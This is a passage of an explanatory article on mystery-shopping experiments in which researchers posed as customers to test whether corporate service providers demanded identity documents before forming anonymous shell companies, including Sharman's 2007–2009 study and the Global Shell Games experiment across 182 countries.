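# Mystery-shopping experiments on forming anonymous shell companies

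## Shell companies, the businesses that sell them, and the identity rule

In mystery-shopping experiments on company formation, researchers pose as customers, ask businesses to set up a company for them, and record whether the businesses ask for proof of identity. Social scientists ran a series of these studies between 2007 and 2021, the largest by email across 182 countries. International standards require governments to ensure that authorities can identify the person behind any company. Many businesses in the studies still offered a company without asking for any identity document, and businesses in the United States and Britain asked less often than those in reputed tax havens.

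### Legal persons with no business

The law treats a company as a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. A company can sign contracts, hold a bank account, own property, sue and be sued in its own name. *Anonymous Companies* (Moon 2022), a law-review article, explains that this separation prevents owners' personal creditors from taking money out of the firm. It also gives owners limited liability, meaning that if the firm fails, they lose only what they put in.

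A trading company has staff and uses these powers to make a product or provide a service, while a shell company has the powers and little else. In *Global Shell Games*, their 2012 report on the 182-country experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out that any country which lets people form companies will, almost by definition, let them form shells, and that a large majority of shells serve lawful purposes. For example, a firm may want a holding company that only owns shares or other assets, and partners in a joint venture may want a company that belongs to neither side.

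Shell companies become a problem when nobody can connect them to a person. Anti-money-laundering rules call the person who really owns or controls a company its beneficial owner, whatever name is on the papers. In an anonymous shell company, no one can find the beneficial owner because no one recorded proof of who it is. Police who trace stolen money to the shell have only a name and a filing date, and the owner can abandon the company and buy another.

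Whether anonymity itself has honest uses is disputed. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, the book that followed the report of the same title, see few if any legitimate business purposes for it. Moon gives examples of honest uses. An anonymous company brought the first abortion drug to the American market when no pharmaceutical firm would, Black entrepreneurs use such companies to avoid customers' prejudice, and survivors of domestic violence use them to trade online without a stalker finding their address. The disagreement is partly over what anonymity means, since Moon is discussing owners whom the public cannot trace, while the international rule concerns owners whom the police cannot trace. A company could hide its owner from the public while a file somewhere identified that owner to the police.

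### Providers, nominees and bearer shares

Clients generally buy a shell from a corporate service provider, a business that prepares the paperwork, files it with the government and pays the fee. Some providers are one person with a website. Others are law or accounting firms that form companies as a sideline, and the biggest are wholesalers that look after tens of thousands of companies through networks of retailers. Prices are modest. *Preventing the misuse of shell companies by regulating corporate service providers*, a 2013 policy brief that Sharman wrote for the Norwegian research institute CMI, gives US$250 as a possible registration fee and another US$1,000 as a possible provider's fee. The process can take a few hours or a few days.

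Many providers will supply a nominee for a further fee. A nominee is a person or firm listed in the records as director, secretary or shareholder in place of the person in control, and signs documents as the client wishes. Anyone who looks the company up finds the nominee's name, which doesn't help identify the client unless the nominee or the provider kept a record of the client. Bearer shares also conceal ownership. A company normally keeps a list of its shareholders, but a bearer share belongs to whoever holds the certificate, so it can change owners without any record.

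In 2013, according to Sharman, all European Union countries, all tax havens and some developing countries required providers to be licensed. The United States did not, and New Zealand law did not require providers to identify their clients. He gives several reasons for such gaps. Rich countries had reformed company law to make formation quick and user-friendly, which unintentionally made anonymity easier. In the United States, the fifty states control company law, so no single legislature is clearly responsible for it. Outside pressure was also uneven. The Seychelles tightened its rules mostly because foreign governments and organisations had pressured it several times since 1996, while the large financial centres faced no similar pressure.

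### The aircraft at Bangkok

On 11 December 2009, an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang landed in Bangkok to refuel. Its airway bill described the load as mechanical parts. Thai authorities, acting on American intelligence, searched the plane and found about 35 tons of arms, including 240-millimetre rockets and portable anti-aircraft missiles. A panel of experts valued them at over US$16 million (United Nations, 2013). The papers pointed to Iran, but the export was illegal regardless of the buyer because North Korea was under a UN arms embargo.

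*Mapping the Labyrinth* (Danssaert, Finardi and Johnson-Thomas, 2010) traces the companies involved. A firm in the United Arab Emirates owned the plane and a firm in Georgia operated it. The Georgian firm had leased it to SP Trading, a New Zealand company less than five months old, which had chartered it to Union Top Management, a Hong Kong company about a month old.

SP Trading had one director, and the New Zealand register listed her as director of at least 50 other companies. According to Findley and colleagues' book, she was 28 and had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A provider paid her fifteen dollars for each document she signed, and she knew nothing of any arms. SP Trading's only shareholder was another company, which belonged to the people behind the provider. A Canadian government agency counted 1,089 New Zealand companies with that same sole shareholder. The provider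 denied any part in illegal activity, as RNZ's *Company denies involvement in illegal arms trade* (2010) reported. It said that a British firm had ordered the company and was responsible for knowing the client.

Danssaert and colleagues had less success tracing the Hong Kong branch. The director on file was listed as a resident of Barcelona, but Spanish law enforcement told them that he did not exist. The UN panel later found that his passport number matched a passport issued to a woman. The researchers then found two more Hong Kong companies behind him, both with the same sole shareholder in the British Virgin Islands, but could trace the companies no further.

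By 2013 the UN panel had concluded that a London formation agent ordered SP Trading on behalf of two Ukrainian nationals, whom it called the company's actual owners. The book therefore oversimplifies when it presents the case as a dead end at the New Zealand director, with the culprits still unknown. But the panel had needed more than three years and requests to over twelve states, and the United Arab Emirates and China had still not answered. It never confirmed who had sent the weapons or who was to receive them. Finardi, Danssaert and Johnson-Thomas (2013), in *Ambushed in Bangkok?*, rejected the panel's finding that the men were complicit, and complained that nobody had yet established who was behind the Hong Kong company or who had paid for the arms. The New Zealand shell thus delayed the identification of its owners by years, and the Hong Kong company's owner was still unidentified when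 the panel closed the case.

There were few consequences in court. Baldwin (2010), in *Arms trading company director faces 76 charges*, reported that the nominee was being prosecuted for making false statements to the Companies Office. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address and then discharged her. Findley and colleagues write that the provider had acted within New Zealand law.

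### What the international rule demands

The standard that was supposed to prevent this comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules. More than 180 countries have committed to its recommendations. The one on companies, Recommendation 33 until 2012 and 24 since, told countries to prevent criminals from misusing legal persons and to ensure that competent authorities could promptly get "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls them.

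Providers, like banks, are supposed to follow the know-your-customer rule, which means establishing who a client is before serving them and checking more carefully where the risk is higher. Under international guidance, providers should be especially careful with clients from corruption-prone countries and with anyone who offers extra money for secrecy. In Sharman's description of a working system, the provider collects a notarised copy of the picture page of the client's passport, along with a utility bill or bank reference as proof of address. It keeps these documents for as long as it serves the client and for some years afterwards. It reports suspicious activity to the national financial intelligence unit and must not warn the client about the report.

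FATF Recommendation 24 does not mention passports. Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* notes that countries have a concrete obligation to register companies, but that most other FATF requirements in this area specify an outcome and leave the method open. A government could therefore, in principle, meet the standard without involving providers. The experiments treat a provider who asks for no documents as breaching the international rule, but justifying this requires showing that no other method achieves the outcome.

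### Three places to look for an owner

Findley and colleagues argue this by elimination in their 2012 report. Authorities might find an owner through police powers, the company register, or the provider's files.

Police powers stop at the border, but shell companies routinely involve more than one country. The company may be in one, the provider in a second and the owner in a third. A court order also cannot obtain information that the provider never collected. One provider told the researchers in an earlier exercise, "Regarding confidentiality, no information is taken, so none can be given."

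Registers look more promising, since no company can exist without filing something with one. In 2012, though, most registers only stored a short list of details about each company. As far as the authors knew, only Jersey's recorded who the beneficial owners were, and they judged that few others were able or willing to copy it.

That left the provider, who deals with the client at the moment of sale and can refuse to proceed without a passport. The researchers said this works only if providers are licensed, legally required to collect identity documents, audited to check that they do, and penalised if they don't. Even then, Sharman grants, people can buy fake passports and notary stamps. The Bangkok case adds a difficulty, because SP Trading's provider dealt with another provider, and a file that names only the next intermediary is of limited help.

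The second step of the argument is the most dated because it relied on what registers did in 2012. In March 2022 the FATF rewrote Recommendation 24, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023) explains that countries must now combine several ways of collecting ownership information. Moon describes a wider move towards open ownership registers. The premise looks sound for the years when most of the experiments took place, when the authorities usually had no ownership information if the provider hadn't asked for any.

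### Why researchers posed as customers

The researchers thought governments' ways of judging whether all this worked were nearly useless. One way was to check each country's laws. In 2000 the FATF began publishing a blacklist of countries that had not adopted its standards, and by 2007 no country was still listed for failing to commit to them, so by that measure the problem was nearly solved. But Findley and colleagues found that the FATF's country evaluations, which grade national laws, correlated only weakly with what providers in those countries did when a stranger asked for a company.

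Providers can ignore even fairly strong rules, as one did in the Seychelles. In 2012 two undercover journalists visited the provider, one of them playing a corrupt Zimbabwean official. It assured him that "we don't even ask about your name or address or anything". The regulator revoked the provider's licence only after the journalists' exposé.

Another measure was the number of prosecutions, or the amount of dirty money that police had seized. Sharman's *Global Shell Games*, a blog post that reuses the title, cites a review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption. Of these, 150 involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, which together laundered US$56.4 billion. The figures come from *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study by van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues (2011). They are good evidence that corrupt officials favor shell companies, but they don't measure how often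 providers break the rule, because the review includes only cases that came to light.

When an anonymous company succeeds in hiding its owner, either no case is brought or the case collapses. In 2002 the Kenyan government turned down a French firm's bid of €6 million for a passport-printing system and signed a €31.89 million contract with an unknown British shell company whose address was a post office box in Liverpool. The shell company proposed to subcontract the work to the same French firm. Investigators could not find out who controlled it, and when the World Bank study appeared nobody had been convicted of corruption. The affair therefore adds nothing to a count of convictions, so a low count might mean that the identity rule works or that it fails completely.

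Journalists who run stings avoid this problem because they observe the sale itself, but each sting covers only one or two providers, too few to show how often providers ask clients to identify themselves. To measure that, someone had to approach a large number of providers as an ordinary client would and record their answers.

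## The first test: one researcher, 54 providers, 2007–2009

In the first study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman 2010), the researcher acted as the customer himself. Sharman, then a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, emailed 54 providers in 22 countries to request a shell company and noted whether each asked for proof of his identity. Forty-five gave a usable answer. Of these, 17 offered a company without asking for any identity document, and 13 of the 17 were in rich countries. Sharman calls this kind of mystery shopping an audit study.

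### The request and the list

Every provider received the same short email. Sharman based it on official reports about financial crime and on his interviews with providers in places such as the British Virgin Islands, Liechtenstein, Samoa and Panama. To sound like a typical client with something to hide, he stressed confidentiality and low tax and said that the money came from an international consultancy project. Consultancy fees are a common cover for bribes. In February 2010, for example, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy charges in the United States. It admitted paying more than £135 million in secret commissions through supposed marketing advisers, using shell companies.

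He also made the business look small, so that a large fee could not explain any laxity he found. His interviews suggested that providers and banks often relax their rules for a client who can promise tens of millions of dollars.

He compiled the list of providers between early 2007 and late 2008. Offshore centres generally license providers, so they can be counted. Most members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, did not, so there was no full register to sample from. He found the first half-dozen providers through advertisements in *The Economist* and most of the offshore ones in the directory of a trade magazine, *Offshore Investment*. The directory listed so many firms in Belize that he took only four. Nine of the 19 providers in OECD countries came from the same two publications, and he took the other ten from the top results of a Google search.

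Most of these were large firms with a public profile. Smaller ones tend to find clients through private bankers, lawyers and other go-betweens, because advertising is expensive and visible to regulators. Sharman therefore expected the firms on his list to be more careful than average.

### What counted as anonymous

A reply was valid if the provider recommended at least one type of company or similar structure and gave prices. Of the 54 providers, 45 sent valid replies. Two of the other nine said they did not form companies, and seven either never answered or promised details they never sent. Sharman kept writing to the 45 until he knew which identity documents, if any, each required.

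Sharman coded an offer as anonymous if the provider asked only for a name, an address and a card number typed into an online form, and as not anonymous if it wanted a notarised passport copy and proof of address. He reasoned that a card number does not prove identity, because the card may belong to a company or to someone else. "Anonymous" here describes what the provider had on file. An investigator who obtained the card records could probably have found Sharman, who was writing under his own name.

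Six providers suggested putting the company under a trust or a foundation, which would have given investigators another layer to get through. Sharman ignored such layers when he coded the replies, because they only slow an investigator down if somebody holds the owner's name. Governments and insiders have often exposed such names. Britain made the Cayman Islands join a European scheme for sharing tax information by threatening to suspend their self-government. The United States went to court and obtained the details of 230,000 offshore payment cards held by its residents. In 2006 an employee of a Liechtenstein bank sold the details of 4,500 accounts to German intelligence for €4.2 million.

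### Who sold without asking

Sharman's totals were as follows.

| | Offshore centres | United States | Other OECD countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers contacted | 35 | 4 | 15 | 54 |
| Valid replies | 28 | 4 | 13 | 45 |
| Required identity documents for a company | 24 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Offered a company without them | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Of those 17, required certified documents for a bank account | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
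| Of those 17, accepted uncertified documents for an account | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Seven of the 13 onshore providers that asked for no proof of identity were in the United Kingdom, four were in the United States, and one each was in Spain and Canada. The four offshore ones were in Belize, Uruguay, Hong Kong and Singapore. Providers in the Bahamas, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Nauru, Panama and the Seychelles all refused to proceed without proof of identity, and nearly all explained that anti-money-laundering rules required them to keep it on file. One provider required a notarised passport copy even though it promised a structure whose true owner no investigator could determine.

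The companies cost between $800 and $3,000 at first and slightly less in each later year. The anonymous ones were a little cheaper, apparently because the provider had less work to do.

The figure of 13 out of 17 is slightly uncertain. The paper gives countries for only 15 onshore providers, the 13 that did not ask for documents and two that did, one in Switzerland and one in the Czech Republic. *The Puppet Masters*, by van der Does de Willebois and colleagues including Sharman, lists all 45 replies individually, which gives 13 of 15 in OECD countries and 4 of 30 elsewhere. The gap is wide on either count. If both groups of providers were equally likely to ask for documents, a split as lopsided as 13 of 17 against 4 of 28 would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand samples. But 11 of the 13 were British or American, and the list includes no providers from France, Germany or Japan,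 so the study is much weaker evidence about rich countries in general than about Britain and the United States.

### Adding a bank account

An anonymous company can hold property or shares without a bank account, but it normally needs one to move money, so Sharman asked the 17 providers to arrange accounts.

Of the 17 providers Sharman asked about accounts, 12 wanted notarised documents and five would proceed on uncertified ones, a failure rate of nearly a third. He writes that an optimist could count the five against all 45 providers that replied and conclude that the rules worked almost 90 per cent of the time, while a pessimist would point out that a criminal can keep trying. On his figures, it took about three emails to find a provider that would sell an anonymous company, and about eleven to find one that would add an account.

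This result also differs in the World Bank book's list, where only four of the 17 appear as accepting uncertified documents for an account, two in Britain and two in the United States. The fifth provider was a bank that claimed a licence from Somalia and operated from Liechtenstein. It had demanded a notarised passport copy before it would form a company, so it never offered an anonymous one.

The most lax offer came from a Wyoming provider, which proposed a company with an American bank account and told Sharman it needed only his contact details. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), he recalled that the firm also suggested he pay to use an employee's Social Security number, which would have obscured the trail further. Wyoming changed its law before he could buy. Anonymous accounts had been getting harder to obtain elsewhere too. One British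 provider had offered accounts in Latvia without identity documents until 2006. All these providers were offering to arrange accounts, and only a later experiment approached banks directly on a large scale.

### The companies he bought

Sharman bought three companies. The English one, André Pascal Enterprises, cost £515.95 and took 45 minutes of form-filling and less than a day to set up. The provider filed the application electronically and became the first shareholder. It then issued bearer share warrants, which removed its name from the share register without adding another. It also supplied a nominee director and a nominee secretary. Sharman signed some papers, but nobody asked him for proof of identity.

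In 2009 he bought a company with a bank account in each of two places to test a provider's published chart of how thoroughly banks in various countries checked their customers. The chart rated the Seychelles and Jersey "very high" and only the United States "low".

For the offshore version, he asked a provider in Singapore for the most secret company and account available. He got Gruppo 20 Enterprises, a Seychelles company with a nominee director and bearer shares, which the Singapore firm had bought from a wholesaler in Hong Kong. The account was at a bank in Cyprus, which the provider recommended because it accepted companies with bearer shares. The bank still required a notarised passport copy, an original bank reference, an original utility bill and a long questionnaire about how he would use the account. It also took the company's only share certificate, so he could not pass the company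 on unnoticed. The package cost €1,754.

The onshore version was BCP Consolidated Enterprises, a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. It opened an online account with one of the five largest American banks, and the total cost was $3,695. Neither the provider nor the bank asked for more than an uncertified scan of Sharman's driving licence, which showed an old address. The association of state officials who run company registration had confirmed to the US Senate that providers do not try to verify driving licences.

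The Nevada company was thus the more secret of the two, although the Seychelles one had every feature that people associate with a tax haven. The Nevada company was not perfectly secret, because the scan came from Sharman's real licence and showed his name, but the provider and the bank could not tell that the licence was real. The coding hides the difference between accepting an unverified scan and requiring no proof at all, since it counts the Nevada provider as having asked for nothing. Later studies created a separate category for such weak proof.

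He also opened two accounts with the bank that claimed a Somali licence, one for himself and one for the Nevada company, at €300 each. He only had to send a scan of the same licence. He could always transfer money into the accounts but never out of them. He suspected a scam, and noted that criminals also have reason to prefer countries where a customer can go to court.

### The seller's country and the company's country

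"Offshore" can describe the provider or the company it sells, and the two often differ. The refusals in the British Virgin Islands came from firms based there, but according to the World Bank list, three British providers would sell a British Virgin Islands company without identity documents. Firms based in the Seychelles insisted on documents, but a provider in Uruguay would supply a Seychelles company without them. An offshore provider could also sell an onshore company, as the Hong Kong provider that asked for no documents did with Delaware companies.

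Most of the onshore providers in the study sold both domestic and foreign companies, in some cases from more than 30 jurisdictions. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues describe an American example in detail. The business was largely one man, who worked by email and website and in six years had set up offshore structures for more than 900 clients, most of them American. In 2010 he was still offering companies from Belize, Nevis, Panama and the Seychelles without requiring any documents from clients, though he did require them for a bank account.

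The finding that offshore centres have stricter standards therefore applies only to the firms located there. Police may still be unable to identify the owner of a company on an offshore register, because a lax seller in London or Nevada may have been the only firm to deal with the client. A government that regulates only the providers on its own territory doesn't prevent this.

Where a company is registered still matters to buyers because it affects how respectable the company looks. One provider advised Sharman to choose Delaware, since people "might look askance" at a company from Vanuatu or Panama. An English or American company could therefore be both easier to obtain without documents and less likely to arouse suspicion afterwards.

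### Would criminals find it easier?

Sharman contacted only a few dozen hand-picked firms, and he conceded that a sample this size called for modest claims. He argued *a fortiori* that if he could buy an anonymous company, criminals could do so even more easily. He was one law-abiding person with a small budget, writing under his own name to fairly prominent firms, and he refused to forge documents because that would have been fraud. Criminals can forge a passport, write to hundreds of providers, and use intermediaries to find the discreet ones.

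This is a convincing argument that anonymous companies were available. A money launderer may need only one, so it makes little difference whether the true share of lax providers was 20 or 40 per cent. However, using his own name, one of Sharman's handicaps, may have helped him. Most of the providers interviewed for *The Puppet Masters* said they checked a prospective client's name with screening software or at least Google. Anyone who looked up Sharman could have found an Australian professor, a more reassuring client than a minister under investigation. But a provider that asked for no documents could not tell whether the professor was really the one writing, so a criminal could have used a harmless name too.

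The argument does not support the comparison between countries, which depends on how Sharman found the providers. The offshore firms came mostly from a trade directory, whereas ten of the 19 onshore ones came from Google, where businesses built around quick online sales are likely to rank high. If online sellers ask for less identification wherever they are, part of the gap between rich countries and offshore centres reflects where he looked. Sharman did not report the answers separately for each source. He is suitably cautious in concluding that offshore centres "may have" higher standards than major OECD economies.

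He was also counting offers, and a provider can ask for documents after making one. van der Does de Willebois and colleagues suspected that some firms asked for documents only as a formality, but they saw no reason for a firm to appear lax while secretly following the rules. Their book contains a possible counterexample. They list the Singapore provider of the Seychelles company as requiring no identity documents, but in describing the purchase they say the firm demanded a notarised passport copy before it formed the company. If the description is right, only three offshore providers were lax.

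### The World Bank's second round

*The Puppet Masters* reports on 102 providers, of which 41 would form a company without adequate proof of identity. It is easy to mistake this for an independent confirmation of Sharman's result. In fact, the 102 include his 45, and only the 57 replies from a second round in 2010 are new. The researchers contacted 163 providers in that round, using a slightly different email. Separating the rounds in the book's lists gives these numbers of providers that offered a company without identity documents:

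| Provider's location | First round | Second round | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 of 4 | 20 of 23 | 24 of 27 |
| United Kingdom | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 8 of 12 |
| Other OECD countries | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Elsewhere | 4 of 30 | 2 of 25 | 6 of 55 |
| Total | 17 of 45 | 24 of 57 | 41 of 102 |

One provider in Thailand wanted a personal visit instead of documents, and the researchers counted that as adequate.

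The second round makes the American result much stronger, since the first round's four American replies were too few to show much. It also repeats the finding that providers elsewhere usually ask for identification. The British result almost reversed. Four of the five British providers in the second round asked for photo identification. They may have tightened their practice by 2010, or the change may have come from the new email or a different choice of firms. Five replies are too few to tell which. Outside the United States, the second round found two lax providers among nine in OECD countries and two among 25 elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance.

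The share of providers giving a valid reply had also dropped, from 83 per cent in the first round to 35 per cent in the second. Some of those who did not reply may have been put off by the request, so the share of lax providers among the replies may overstate the share among all providers. The authors accepted that their sample could not be statistically representative and that it allowed no conclusion about the OECD as a whole.

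In 2012 a journalist from the American public radio network NPR repeated the test with one company in Belize and one in Delaware. According to Good Authority, the Belize firm followed the identity rule and the Delaware firm asked no questions. Two purchases add little to the evidence, but Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) later found the same pattern of better compliance offshore in *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 176 countries.

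## The global experiment of 2010–2012: design and overall results

Every firm in Sharman's first study received the same email, so he could not tell what made a provider careful, and he had too few firms to compare countries. For a larger experiment, called Global Shell Games, he joined the American political scientists Michael Findley of the University of Texas at Austin and Daniel Nielson of Brigham Young University. Between 2010 and 2012 they wrote to 3,773 providers, posing as 21 invented consultants. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 616 of 7,146 approaches, or 8.6 per cent, brought an offer of a company with no identity document required. Those offers made up 22 per cent of the replies.

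### Finding the providers

Findley and colleagues had no full register of firms to sample from, so they compiled a list by searching Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar terms for every country in the world. They found 1,785 firms in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries that are not tax havens.

They then ran separate experiments on two samples. The international sample contained all 1,988 firms outside the United States and 63 American ones, and the United States sample contained the remaining 1,722. Using separate samples let them tailor some emails, such as one to American firms that mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. It also kept the American firms, nearly half the list, from dominating the results for firms elsewhere.

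Allred and colleagues report that they registered their design and analysis plan with a research consortium before starting. The plan sorted countries into types in advance, which matters because anyone who divides thousands of emails into enough groups afterwards will find one in which some wording seems to have worked.

### Twenty-one consultants

Each email came from a man who said he was a consultant and wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. Providers had told the researchers, in interviews and at industry conferences, that these were the usual reasons. The email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider would need.

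The researchers gave each man one of the most common male names in his supposed country. Eight consultants came from small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark and New Zealand, which the team nicknamed "Norstralia". Another eight came from countries with a reputation for corruption, four from places the researchers expected providers to associate with terrorism, and one from the United States. If a consultant was not a native English speaker, they put two language mistakes in the email to make it more convincing.

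The researchers used a low-risk email from an ordinary Norstralian consultant as the placebo and compared the other emails with it. Eleven other versions changed the consultant's country or line of work, mentioned the identity rule or a penalty, offered extra money, or altered some other detail. One version left out the question about identity documents, which let the researchers check whether the question itself prompted firms to ask for them.

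The researchers randomly assigned a version to each provider, as in a drug trial. With thousands of firms, this should spread the careful and careless ones evenly across the versions. If firms then demand a passport less often after one version than after the placebo, the wording is the likely cause. The team found few imbalances in the types of country and firm across versions, and reported that correcting for them made no meaningful difference. The overall totals pool all the versions, so they reflect responses to a mix of harmless-looking and suspicious customers.

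The researchers approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, to lower the chance that it would notice the experiment. If a firm didn't answer within about a week, they sent a reminder. If it answered without mentioning identity documents, they asked again. They worked from the United States but routed the emails to look as if they came from various countries in Europe and East Asia.

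### Sorting the answers

Findley and colleagues sorted the result of each approach into one of five categories. Two coders independently classified every reply, following a written manual, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements.

A compliant provider asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document. One firm in St Kitts, for example, wanted certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus reference letters from a bank and a business associate. A partially compliant provider asked for weaker identification, such as a plain scan of a passport. The first study had no partially compliant category. A non-compliant provider offered a company without asking for any identity documents. One told the consultant that it needed only a name for the new company.

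The remaining categories were refusal and no response. Some firms refused because they thought the email was a fraud, and one suggested that the sender would die "poor and sad". Other refusals were less final. An American provider that received one of the emails hinting at terrorism replied with insults, but added that it wouldn't consider the job for less than $5,000 a month and would look at a serious proposal.

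The 2022 tabulation gives these counts, from which the percentages follow:

| Outcome | Approaches | Share of approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 4,365 | 61.1% | – |
| Refusal | 747 | 10.5% | 27% |
| Compliant or partially compliant | 1,418 | 19.8% | 51% |
| Non-compliant | 616 | 8.6% | 22% |
| Total | 7,146 | 100% | 100% (2,781 replies) |

Findley and colleagues report rates of 60.5 per cent for non-response and 8.7 per cent for non-compliance, which differ slightly from the rates calculated from their own counts. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

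### 8.6 per cent or 22 per cent

The 8.6 per cent rate is based on every approach, including those that got no reply, so it can be used to estimate how many emails a customer would need to send to get an anonymous company. For how providers treat the customers they deal with, the better measure is the 22 per cent rate, which is based only on replies. Excluding refusals as well leaves 2,034 replies from firms that were willing to sell, and 30 per cent of those asked for no identification.

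The 2012 report gives a higher headline figure, that firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of replies, because it adds the partially compliant replies to the non-compliant ones. More than half of the other 52 per cent were refusals rather than compliant replies. A refusal does prevent the firm from supplying an anonymous company, but firms also refused because they were busy or did not want the business, so refusals are weak evidence of how firms treat the customers they accept. On the published percentages, firms asked for certified photo identification in only about a quarter of all replies.

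That is roughly a third of the firms willing to sell, well below the share in Sharman's first study. The drop fits his expectation that the prominent firms on his list were more careful than average, but the new list also had far more American firms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prominence.

The 22 per cent figure also depends on how many American firms the searches found. Without those firms, the 2022 counts give 342 non-compliant answers among 2,121 replies, or 16 per cent. Non-compliant answers as a share of all approaches barely change, at 8.2 per cent, because American firms were laxer when they replied but much less likely to reply.

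### The Dodgy Shopping Count

The study introduced the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get one non-compliant offer. It is one divided by the non-compliance rate, so a rate of 5 per cent gives a count of 20, and a lower count means an anonymous company is easier to get. For the whole experiment, the non-compliance rate of 8.6 per cent gives a count of between 11 and 12. A few shoppers who need dozens of emails raise this average, and more than half would get a non-compliant offer within eight emails.

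The count overstates providers' compliance, as the authors acknowledge, because silence, refusal and partial compliance are all treated as compliance. A plain scan of a passport is easy to fake. If accepting one is also treated as a failure to comply, the failure rate rises to about 19 per cent of approaches and the count drops to about five.

High counts can also result from very different behaviour. Firms in the Cayman Islands often demanded certified documents, firms in Denmark often demanded weaker proof of identity, and firms in Utah often refused or did not reply. Where no firm made a non-compliant offer, the formula would divide by zero, so the charts show a count of 100.

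The same rate gives the chance of success after any number of attempts. If each approach succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, then the chance of at least one offer in *n* approaches is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at the printed 8.7 per cent, ten approaches give a 60 per cent chance of at least one success, and thirty give about 93 per cent. Sending thirty emails takes perhaps an afternoon. So even at this more flattering rate, where more than nine approaches in ten fail, the rule would not delay a patient customer for long.

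The calculation is accurate only if the customer picks providers at random from the whole list. Providers in one country share laws and regulators, so their answers tend to be similar. In eight of the countries that received at least 25 approaches, including Jersey, Denmark and the Cayman Islands, no firm made a non-compliant offer, so thirty emails to firms there would probably all have failed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no provider in half of all countries would sell an anonymous company and that 17.4 per cent of approaches succeeded in the other half. The average would still be 8.7 per cent, but a customer who sent all thirty emails to one country chosen at random would have about a 50 per cent chance of an offer instead of 93 per cent.

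The experiment also included second messages to the same firms, which are not independent attempts. If every firm that made a non-compliant offer did so both times, the 616 offers came from only 308 firms. Firms might also share information about a customer who writes to all of them, or report that customer, and a few did threaten to go to the police.

A determined criminal, however, could learn which countries are lax and start there instead of choosing at random, which would raise his chances above the formula's. The 93 per cent is best taken as a rough figure for a persistent customer with no inside knowledge who emails widely.

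### What silence meant

Whether 8.6 or 22 per cent better describes providers' conduct depends largely on why 4,365 approaches went unanswered. A provider who finds a customer suspicious may delete the email, which the researchers call "soft" compliance. If most of the unanswered approaches were soft compliance, the identity rule was working much better than the replies suggest.

Findley and colleagues tested whether firms had stayed silent because of risk. Using a different Norstralian name, they emailed every firm that had never replied and asked only whether it was still in business and helping customers. The message did not mention confidentiality, tax or liability. In the international sample, 91 per cent of these firms ignored it, as did 92 per cent in the United States sample. The researchers concluded that a large majority of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

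Some of the firms probably never intended to serve foreign strangers, since a search for "business law" finds ordinary law practices as well as company sellers. Among American law firms, 83 per cent of approaches went unanswered. If the 8 or 9 per cent that answered the harmless email had all left the approach unanswered to avoid a risky customer, and the same share applied to every unanswered approach, there would be about 350 to 390 hidden refusals. Adding those to the replies would lower the non-compliance rate from 22 per cent to just under 20.

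The follow-up could still have missed some screening. A firm that avoids risk by never answering unknown foreigners would have ignored the harmless email too. The researchers also sent the follow-up only to firms that had answered nothing, so it does not cover firms that replied to one consultant and ignored the other. The random assignment fills part of that gap. In the international sample, 45 per cent of placebo emails went unanswered, compared with 58 per cent of those hinting at terrorism, so some firms did ignore customers because they were worried about them.

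In 2022 the authors based their argument on refusal rates instead. Firms refused high-risk and low-risk customers at similar rates, which they took as a sign that silent screening was decisive in only a small minority of cases. That argument is weaker than the follow-up because firms that screen by not replying aren't counted as refusals.

### One experiment, several sets of numbers

The team published the experiment in several places, and the totals differ. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a post on the website of the American Journal of Political Science (AJPS), reports more than 3,500 emails. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief Zimmerman prepared for EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives slightly fewer emails and firms than the 2012 report but reprints the same table of results. *Using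 Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013) describes a part of the experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to 1,264 firms.

| Publication | Emails | Firms | Countries | Emails it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findley and colleagues, 2012 report | 7,466 | 3,773 | 182 | All versions, both samples |
| Zimmerman, EGAP brief | 7,456 | 3,771 | 180 | All versions, both samples |
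| Findley and colleagues, 2022 paper | 7,146 | almost 3,800 | over 170 | Both samples pooled |
| AJPS, 2014 post | over 3,500 | – | 178 | Low-risk and high-risk customers |
| Findley and colleagues, 2013 article | – | 1,264 | 182 | Rules, penalties, norms, American customer |
| Allred and colleagues, 2017 article | 2,161 | 1,639 | 176 | Rules, penalties, norms |

Most of the variation comes from what each publication covers. Each journal article analyses only some versions of the email, so it includes only the firms that received them. The 2012 and 2022 totals differ by 320 emails, about 4 per cent, but the share of replies that asked for no identification is 22 per cent in both. The 2022 paper is also inconsistent about the date of the first round, placing it in 2011–12 in one passage and in 2010–11 in others.

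The articles share the design and most of their authors, and they appear to draw on the same emails, so matching results are not independent confirmation. One such result, found in both the 2012 report and the article by Allred and colleagues, is that offshore providers complied more often.

### Offers, requests and firms

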